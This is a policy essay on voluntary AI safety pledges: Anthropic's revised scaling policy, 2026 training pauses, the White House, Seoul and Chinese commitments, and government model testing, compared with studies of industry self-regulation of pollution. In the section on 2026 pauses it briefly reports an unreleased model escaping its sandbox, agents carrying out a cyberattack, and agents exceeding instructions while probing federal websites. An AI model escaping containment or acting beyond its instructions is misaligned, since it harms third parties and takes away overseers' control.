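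Anthropic may have gained from the impression that its commitments were stronger than they were. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed that it had made regulation less likely. He also conceded that statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

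Anthropic did not breach the terms of its written policy by replacing it, because the policy always allowed for revision and the company announced the change before it needed to break the old promise. But people rely on what a company leads them to expect as well as on its exact words. If Anthropic gained trust, staff or political goodwill because people took the promise to be unconditional, its right to revise the policy does not fully answer the complaint that it failed to deliver what they expected in return.

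Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company to face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz took a similar view and credited Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the commitment later.

Customers do not seem to have punished Anthropic much for dropping the pledge. Four days later, Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute would have overshadowed most other news about Anthropic, so the ranking is not a reliable test of how customers reacted to the dropped pledge, but it fits the evidence from older industries.

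### Is an honest weaker promise worth more?

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but they came to see it more positively. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have left it behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the extra danger from its models. Or it could admit in advance that it would not pause alone. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

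The argument is strongest for an official who has to plan around the promise. Suppose a pause would be worth 100 to the public and the company is 10% likely to carry it out, while a more modest safeguard would be worth 30 and the company is 90% likely to provide it. On average, the modest promise is worth 27 and the promise to pause is worth 10. The promise to pause would be better only if the company were more than 27% likely to keep it. An official who knows that no company will pause alone can also look for another way to bring about a pause.

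This comparison treats the chance of a pause as fixed, but a promise to pause can change that chance. Williams and Freund recognise that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards a greater risk to the company's reputation. A company loses more trust by breaking a promise that people expected it to keep. If it announces that it will not pause alone, it reduces this penalty, which might have made it pause.

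A strong promise can also do some good before anyone tests it. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic build defences against misuse that it would not otherwise have built. Many teams had to cooperate on them, and a public requirement gave everyone the same goal. But he attributes most of this effect to the embarrassment of missing a declared goal, not to the threat of a pause, and thinks it works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, the Roadmap could preserve much of the benefit. But Anthropic can revise its Roadmap goals, so the embarrassment will depend on whether people notice when it makes a goal easier.

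The weaker promise also comes from a company that has just shown it will withdraw a promise when circumstances change. Habryka argued that nobody can make firm commitments while experimenting with different ones. An honest weaker promise is therefore worth more only if the company makes it harder to abandon than the one it replaces. Williams and Freund suggest some ways to do this that would burden the company fairly little, including a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap and a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

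### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the following seven months. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) connects the pause to a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents.

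The second pause became public in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later, the company delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

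These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. They don't contradict Karnofsky, however, because they followed embarrassing incidents rather than a capability threshold set in advance. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and it had a commercial reason to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. If pausing training freed chips to serve customers, the pauses would have cost OpenAI less than it appeared.

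Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, postponing the training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well models follow their developers' intentions and human values). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Anthropic also began moving more than 100 employees from model development to safety and security, after already moving dozens.

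Anthropic had listed its shares that month. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they rose by about 7% when the market opened. This figure is not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and investors may also have responded to other news, including Amodei's assurance that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Still, the rise gives no sign that investors expected a six-week delay to seriously damage Anthropic's business. A brief pause may harm a company's competitive position less than companies suggest when they explain why they cannot stop alone.

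### Calls for a joint slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, but that one company doing so alone would mostly hand the lead to whichever developer kept going. OpenAI instead argued that week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should ultimately determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

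Their positions moved closer in September. Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be hard to reach. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of several of the largest AI companies joined the call. Later that month, President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

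A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down. If nobody else agrees, it can carry on as before and still claim to have asked for restraint. But a sincere company would make the same call, because both players in the two-company game prefer joint restraint to a race. Sincere and insincere companies differ in whether they will accept a check on their own work. The first step in Amodei's September plan was to give evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic adopted that step without waiting for its rivals.

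Competition can also push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practices had drawn them to Anthropic. He claims that the other companies then became much more interested in those practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model, and Anthropic's promise to pause did not lead its rivals to slow down with it.

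Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that trying to lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one to build more powerful AI and the other to adopt better safety practices. This is worthwhile only if the safety practices improve enough to offset the faster development. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards fall well short.

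### What a conditional promise needs

A company can avoid being the only one to hold back by promising to do so if its rivals do. Such a promise needs a clear trigger, or each company can decide that it does not apply yet. Anthropic's experience with biological tests shows how hard it is to base a trigger on what a model can do. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Within six weeks, Anthropic had to clarify that this meant doubling the rate at which AI itself improves, not doubling researchers' productivity.

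Dates and amounts of computing power are easier to measure than a model's abilities, but they match the danger less closely. A company could use both kinds of trigger, for instance by agreeing to independent tests of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and to a pause if the testers found a named ability. The agreement also needs a rule for ending the pause. Anthropic's June proposal called for rules on what would start a pause, what would lift it and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Competition law may limit how far rivals can agree on such rules among themselves.

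Each company also needs to see what the others are doing. Suppose the two companies play the earlier game ten times, without any outside penalty, and each stops honouring the promise once it discovers that the other has cheated. A company that cheats earns 4 rather than 3 in every round before its rival finds out, and 2 rather than 3 in every round afterwards. If its rival finds out after one round, it earns 22 in total, compared with 30 for honouring the promise throughout. If its rival takes six rounds to find out, it earns 32. The threat of retaliation also weakens near the end, because fewer rounds remain.

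It could take a long time to detect that a company had broken a pause. Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead (Quartz, 2026). It concluded that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Evaluators working inside each company could help if they were allowed to tell its rivals whether it had stopped. They would not need to reveal how its models work.

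Amodei's November proposals include a simpler condition, under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Anyone who knew when a model was ready and when the developer first used it for this work could check whether the developer had waited. But the agreement would have to define "significantly more powerful", and only the developer currently knows these dates.

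## The threat of regulation as a reason to promise

A company that expects new rules may promise to behave well in the hope of avoiding them. It can also have a reason to keep the promise, because breaking it may revive the demand for a law. This political reaction, which is T in the keeping condition, matters most for promises that protect outsiders, since customers seldom punish a company for breaking those. The best evidence comes from American pollution programmes of the 1990s, in which companies volunteered for measures that no law required.

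### How a threatened law supports a promise

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a law. A company that cares only about money will accept a voluntary programme when

V ≤ p × L

A company will accept a programme if its cost, V, is no more than pL, where L is the cost of complying with the threatened law and p is the chance that the law passes if there is no agreement. If the law would cost the company 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, the company will accept a programme costing up to 60. If the chance is only 10%, it will accept no more than 10.

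This is the most the company would pay, and the actual amount depends on bargaining power. Suppose the law would give the public protection worth 200, or 2 for every 1 the company spends. A voluntary programme lets the company choose the cheapest methods, so each 1 it spends buys protection worth 2.5. The government will accept any programme that protects the public at least as well, on average, as rejecting it and pursuing the law would. The figures are invented.

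| Chance of a law | Average protection from holding out | Cheapest programme the government would accept | Costliest programme the company would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | Costs 8, protection 20 | Costs 10, protection 25 |
| 60% | 120 | Costs 48, protection 120 | Costs 60, protection 150 |
| 80% | 160 | Costs 64, protection 160 | Costs 80, protection 200 |

If the chance of a law is 60%, both sides gain from any programme costing between 48 and 60. If the government sets the terms, the public gets protection worth 150. If the company sets them, the public gets 120 and the company saves 12. An agreement is possible even at 10%, but the best one protects the public only an eighth as well as the law would. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) likewise finds that, for a single company, a mutually beneficial agreement always exists and is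 generally stronger when a law is more likely.

Once the company has signed, its incentive to keep the promise, T, depends on how much a breach would raise the chance of a law. If a breach would raise it from 10% to 40%, and the law would cost the company 100, T is 30. If the legislature is so divided that the chance would rise only from 5% to 8%, T is 3. T is also small when a law is almost certain to pass anyway, because keeping the promise would not prevent it.

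A pledge can therefore remove the threat that gave the company a reason to keep it. Lawmakers who think the problem is solved drop their bill, campaigners turn to other causes, and starting again may take years. The company that accepted a cost of 60 to avoid a likely law then has much less to fear from breaking its promise. A legislature could guard against this by passing the law in advance and suspending it as long as an independent body finds that the companies are keeping their promises.

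An industry of several companies has a further problem, because companies that do nothing still benefit if the others prevent a law from passing. Segerson and Miceli find that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that some companies may still volunteer when the government threatens a tax unless the whole industry meets a target.

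Suppose five companies each face an expected cost of 60 from a threatened law, and can prevent it by meeting a target that costs 150 in total. Three companies could pay 50 each while the other two pay nothing. None of the three would leave, because the remaining two would then have to pay 75 each, which is more than the law's expected cost. They would give up, and the company that left would face the expected cost of 60 again. So a pledge can survive without every developer, but the companies that sign it pay to prevent a law that would also have affected the others.

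### Acting early to head off a law

Companies sometimes improve their conduct before anyone has proposed a bargain. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain that people who want a law have to organise, inform themselves and lobby, and will do so only if the law would improve matters enough to be worth the effort. Companies can discourage them by making part of the improvement voluntarily.

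If a law would be worth 100 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 30, people gain 70 by campaigning. If the companies first introduce safeguards worth 75, the law would add only 25, so nobody campaigns. The public is slightly better off than it would have been after paying for the campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter rule. But companies can offer much less when people find it hard to organise. If the campaign would cost 80, safeguards worth 25 are enough to prevent it.

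In this example the public never loses, because people know what the safeguards are worth and can still campaign if they are dissatisfied. Early action can do harm when either condition fails. If people believe the safeguards are worth 75 when they are really worth 40, the public ends up with 40 when it could have had 70. The public also loses if the companies withdraw the safeguards after the campaign breaks up. Both dangers are serious for AI, since outsiders struggle to judge a developer's internal safety work and developers have already revised their policies several times. People in other countries may also bear some of the risk without a say over American law.

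Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea with data on toxic chemical releases in the United States, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases faster in states where more people belonged to these groups. Those states may also have had customers and employees who cared more about the environment, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole difference.

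Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that government programmes that reward participating companies with publicity and technical help may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has ruled out a tax. Such a programme does not forestall a law, because none was coming. It may still achieve a little, but companies have no political reason to do more.

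### One company's accident and the whole industry's name

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also damaged the reputations of other chemical companies. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except those living within a few miles of a plant.

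King and Lenox describe this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the rest. A company that risks an accident ignores most of the political damage. If an accident would make a law 30 percentage points more likely, and the law would cost each of five companies 100, the expected damage to the industry is 150. The careless company bears only 30 of that, so its rivals, who bear the other 120, have a reason to police it.

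Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names the threat of government regulation as the most obvious pressure behind such efforts. But an association can also protect its members' shared reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing the hazard. A common code may even help the worst members by making them look like the best.

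### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to follow it. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

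King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using legally required emissions reports. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members were dirtier than their competitors at the start, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade, so the fall in members' emissions is not in itself evidence that the programme worked.

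Later research suggests that the result depends on the kind of harm. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count it among the studies that found voluntary programmes counterproductive. The same two researchers found a benefit for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution harms other people. If so, voluntary AI codes should do more to prevent failures that embarrass the developer than misuse that harms strangers.

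The programme eventually became stricter. From 2005 it required every member to obtain independent third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox with contributing to improvements.

### The dispute over 33/50

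In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. The EPA offered them certificates and good publicity, did not require them to set their own targets, and let them drop out without penalty. It announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

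The programme measured progress from 1988, three years before it began, so earlier reductions counted towards the goal. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the decline from 1991 to 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. An earlier study had credited the programme with much of the improvement.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had joined the programme. Emissions fell no faster at plants that had told the EPA they were committed to the programme than at comparable plants that had not. This comparison could miss a real effect, however. If head office joined and ordered every plant to pollute less, both groups would have improved together. In another plant-level study, which also included companies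 that had never joined, Bi and Khanna (2009) found that committed plants did reduce their emissions.

Companies may have joined the EPA's 33/50 program to get lighter enforcement, although the agency said that participants would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention". Innes and Sam (2008) found that participants did receive lighter scrutiny, that their pollution fell, and that more companies joined where environmental groups were strong. If lighter enforcement was a motive, 33/50 was a weaker test of goodwill alone than it appeared.

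EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports that Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found that the programmes fell short of expectations. Darnall blamed weak goals and companies that took credit for joining without doing what they had agreed to do. Darnall also suggested that companies outside the programmes may have stronger goals.

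### Separating the threat from the pledge

Companies often face a voluntary programme and a possible law at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one changed their behaviour. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, tried to separate the two effects in the metal-finishing industry. The EPA proposed a rule on the industry's wastewater in 1995 and a stricter version in 2001. Meanwhile, it ran a voluntary programme with seven environmental goals for companies to meet by 2002.

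The study followed 199 plants, including 65 that had joined the programme. Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 49% across the sample but by only 7% among participants, who had started from a much lower level. After allowing for such differences, Brouhle and colleagues found that the programme reduced emissions little, if at all, over the whole period, although participants made more progress than other plants in the later years. Plants that cut their use of the chemicals covered by the proposed rule made large reductions, whether or not they had joined.

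This supports the view that the threat mattered more than the pledge, but the measure of the threat is imperfect. Brouhle and colleagues measured it by the change in the share of each plant's emissions that came from chemicals the rule might cover. A plant that phased out one of these chemicals because it had become expensive would look as if it were responding to the threat. Another weakness is that the rule concerned water, while the study measured emissions to air.

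In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule, after calculating that compliance would close half of the industry's small contract shops. Companies had cut pollution because they expected a rule that never applied to them, so a threat can work without being carried out. But it has to look real at the time, and as late as 2001 the EPA had argued that leaving the industry out would be wrong.

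### A regulator in the background

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit power stations and judge how well the operators run them. King and Lenox cite a study by Joseph Rees, who thought the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

Unlike Responsible Care, the institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a power station and which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the NRC, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry was also small, and regulation limited competition between operators, so a careful operator had less reason to fear losing business to a careless one.

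There is no group of American operators outside the institute to compare with its members, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to self-regulation. The contrast with Responsible Care still fits the keeping condition, because an inspector who reports to a regulator raises both the chance that others discover a breach and the penalty for it.

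AI developers, like the nuclear operators, are few and share the consequences of each other's accidents. Unlike the operators, they compete fiercely and have no federal regulator that can close them down.

Even a strong regulator may get different results from monitoring companies than from threatening them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves when regulators were closely monitoring them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that volunteers under direct threat may want only to placate the regulator, and may lose interest once the threat has passed.

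Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. A government that relies on pledges will tend to get the best results from companies with good compliance records, which are the ones it has least reason to worry about.

### How likely a federal AI law has looked

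The chance of a law, p, has clearly changed since the first AI pledges, though nobody can observe it directly. In 2023 federal legislation looked plausible. Sam Altman asked the Senate in May to require licenses for the most capable models, and Senate leaders spent the autumn consulting executives and critics about a bill. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October. A company that made a pledge that summer could reasonably hope to influence a law or avoid one.

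By 2025 the threat of regulation came mainly from the states, and some federal politicians were trying to remove it. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strike it. California and New York then enacted safety laws for the largest developers. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Early in Trump's term, the government's AI testing body, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had also seemed likely to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

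The White House became more interested in safety in 2026. Axios reports that in May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Segerson and Miceli's model would predict this sequence, though the companies may have agreed to the tests for other reasons, and negotiations probably began before the reports.

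A law did not become correspondingly more likely. On 29 September, the day the companies signed their accord with Trump, opponents in Congress blocked an AI safety-review bill. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter federal rules. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Unless he changes his mind, a company that breaks its word before his term ends in January 2029 has little reason to fear that Congress will respond with a law.

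A developer has more to fear from the president, who can act without Congress, as the White House did in June when it restricted access to Anthropic's models. Such powers strengthen safety promises only if officials use them against companies that break their promises. The Pentagon used its powers against Anthropic because the company kept its limits on military use, so a developer can't assume that the government will support its promises.

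State laws also put pressure on companies, and may explain why some now ask for federal ones. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls on Congress to require government testing of the most capable models before release, annual independent audits and enforceable penalties. In return, Congress would override state laws that regulate the same risks. A company gains from this exchange if complying with a single federal law costs less than complying with several states' rules. It also gains if the federal law holds back less careful rivals.

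OpenAI's proposal would let CAISI recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Whether such a law would raise or lower T depends on what it replaced. It would be a clear gain where no state law applied, but might weaken the threat if it prevented states from passing anything stricter.

### Whether pledges prepared the way for law or displaced it

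The case that pledges prepare the way for law is strongest in the states and in government testing. AI developers voluntarily wrote safety frameworks before California required the largest developers to publish them, so lawmakers could draw on existing documents. OpenAI lists the White House commitments, CAISI's testing agreements and state laws as foundations for a federal system. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the testing body in 2024 survived a change of president, and three more companies signed similar ones in 2026. A future Congress could make this testing compulsory without creating a new institution.

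Böhringer and Rutherford report an older case of company promises displacing regulation, in which campaigns for voluntary agreements on global warming led several developed countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes and other measures. In the AI debate, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar charge about Anthropic's old commitments. According to Basu, the September accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of AI safety failures. Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", but Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

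The accord probably did not cause the defeat of the safety-review bill. The two happened on the same day but may share a cause, and the president already opposed legislation before the accord. Federal policy in late 2026 seems to fit Lyon's account better, in which officials turn to voluntary programmes because binding ones are politically infeasible. It is more plausible that pledges displaced legislation in 2023, when Congress was considering its options and the pledges offered a reason to wait. But Congress might well have passed nothing anyway, since it has failed to pass many technology bills on which no company had made a pledge.

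A company's later conduct is better evidence of what it wanted from a pledge. A company that meant the pledge as preparation for regulation should support a bill that makes the same duties compulsory, while one that meant it as a substitute would cite the pledge as a reason to vote against the bill. Even support is weak evidence for now, because a company risks little by endorsing a bill that the president is likely to veto.

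## What AI companies have promised governments since 2023

A government can get a promise from a company in weeks, while a law may take years. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces one federal scheme to April 2026, when Anthropic announced how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary review of such models, and they had finished designing it by early August. Officials also want information from developers, who know much more about what the next models will be able to do. A voluntary agreement also lets a government test a requirement before making it compulsory.

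These aims can conflict. Rival companies that have to agree on a text within weeks will probably settle on vague wording, from which officials learn little about the companies or how a future rule would work.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. The table summarizes each promise and its main limit.

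| Promise | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts try to make models behave dangerously (red-teaming) | Covers only major public releases |
| Work towards sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | Sets no minimum amount of sharing |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make a trained model work, from hackers and insiders | Uses the company's own protection of its trade secrets as the standard |
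| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Sets no minimum reward |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | Covers only systems introduced after the company has developed a watermark |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | Lets companies withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish |
| Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias | Sets no budget |
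| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Sets no budget |

Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the White House called the promises a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

Promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The July 2023 text gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models then on the market as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the clause exempted the chatbots people were using at the time but covers almost every model the companies sell today. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, the promises don't apply to a new model unless it is more powerful than the best one already available.

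The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the September signatories, instead compared each model with the company's own most advanced one. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some test, and a company whose own best scores 70 releases one that scores 85. The September wording covers the new model, but the July wording does not, because it compares models with the industry's best. Neither covers a cheap new model that scores 65, although it may attract far more users, including more who would misuse it.

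The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect. Under that wording, the promises continued past the Biden administration and are arguably still in force, because Congress has passed no such rules. But the clause doesn't specify which regulations count. California now requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company could claim that part of its promise has expired.

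None of the eight promises obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing, so a company could report a serious danger and still release the model without breaking any of them. The White House also assigned no official body to check compliance, which left outside researchers to score the companies.

### Seoul and the promise not to proceed

Governments next tried to connect test results to decisions. At a British summit in November 2023, leading developers backed testing advanced models for safety before release, and Britain announced an AI Safety Institute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The British and South Korean governments went further in May 2024 with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul.

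Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. It agreed to publish these details in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below a threshold.

This was a much stronger promise than any from 2023, because a company that kept it might have to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, so it can change what it has promised by rewriting its framework. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it removed a threshold that its models were approaching. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the AI Safety Newsletter judged such policies useful as one layer of defence but argued that they needed to be combined with binding regulation.

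Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others. The absence of other Chinese developers weakened the signatories' promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, because most of their Chinese rivals had not made the same promise.

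### China's commitments of December 2024

Seven months after Seoul, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to red-team their models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for security. Some of the wording was identical to the Seoul text, and Singer thinks the Chinese commitments were probably modelled on it.

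The Chinese version covers data and infrastructure security more thoroughly and has a separate line on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It puts much less weight on red lines that would stop a project. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and may have considered red lines too restrictive.

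A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work on them. Working groups from the same alliance had made recommendations and drawn up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020. Singer describes this earlier work as the foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is the clearest case of a government using AI pledges to prepare for regulation. A Chinese company has more reason to take a pledge seriously because the same ministry may later turn it into law, but it has most reason to keep the parts the ministry cares about, which may not be the parts that protect people in other countries.

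### Testing by the US government

In the American testing agreements, developers promise access to their models rather than general good conduct. By May 2026 CAISI, the government's testing body, had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's AI plans, and had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reports that the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research.

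CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and can test unreleased models, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. This gives officials information they could not get from a press release or a published safety report. Agreeing to give access is also a better signal of a developer's care than a general pledge, because access is riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one.

But the announced terms do not require developers to delay a model if CAISI finds a problem, and they do not require CAISI to publish its findings. Politics can also disrupt CAISI itself. Axios reports that Chris Fall became its director in 2026 after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

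The voluntary 30-day review that Trump ordered in June 2026 gives the government no authority to approve or block a model launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. Officials completed the details in August but would not reveal what the scheme contained or which companies had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

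Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help people cheat on them or attack computers. But if the commitments themselves are secret, customers and voters cannot tell whether a company has kept them. Only officials could punish a breach, and they may not want to admit that their scheme has failed.

The Center for American Progress argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only", because the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic's models and was pressing other companies to join. Those controls rested on separate legal powers, but a company could still agree to a review because it feared them, and its agreement would then be little evidence of how much it cares about safety.

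### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

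*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Both had signed the 2023 commitments. Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. A company that writes its own promise can choose one that is easy to keep. In Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary programmes, the public gets less when the company sets the terms.

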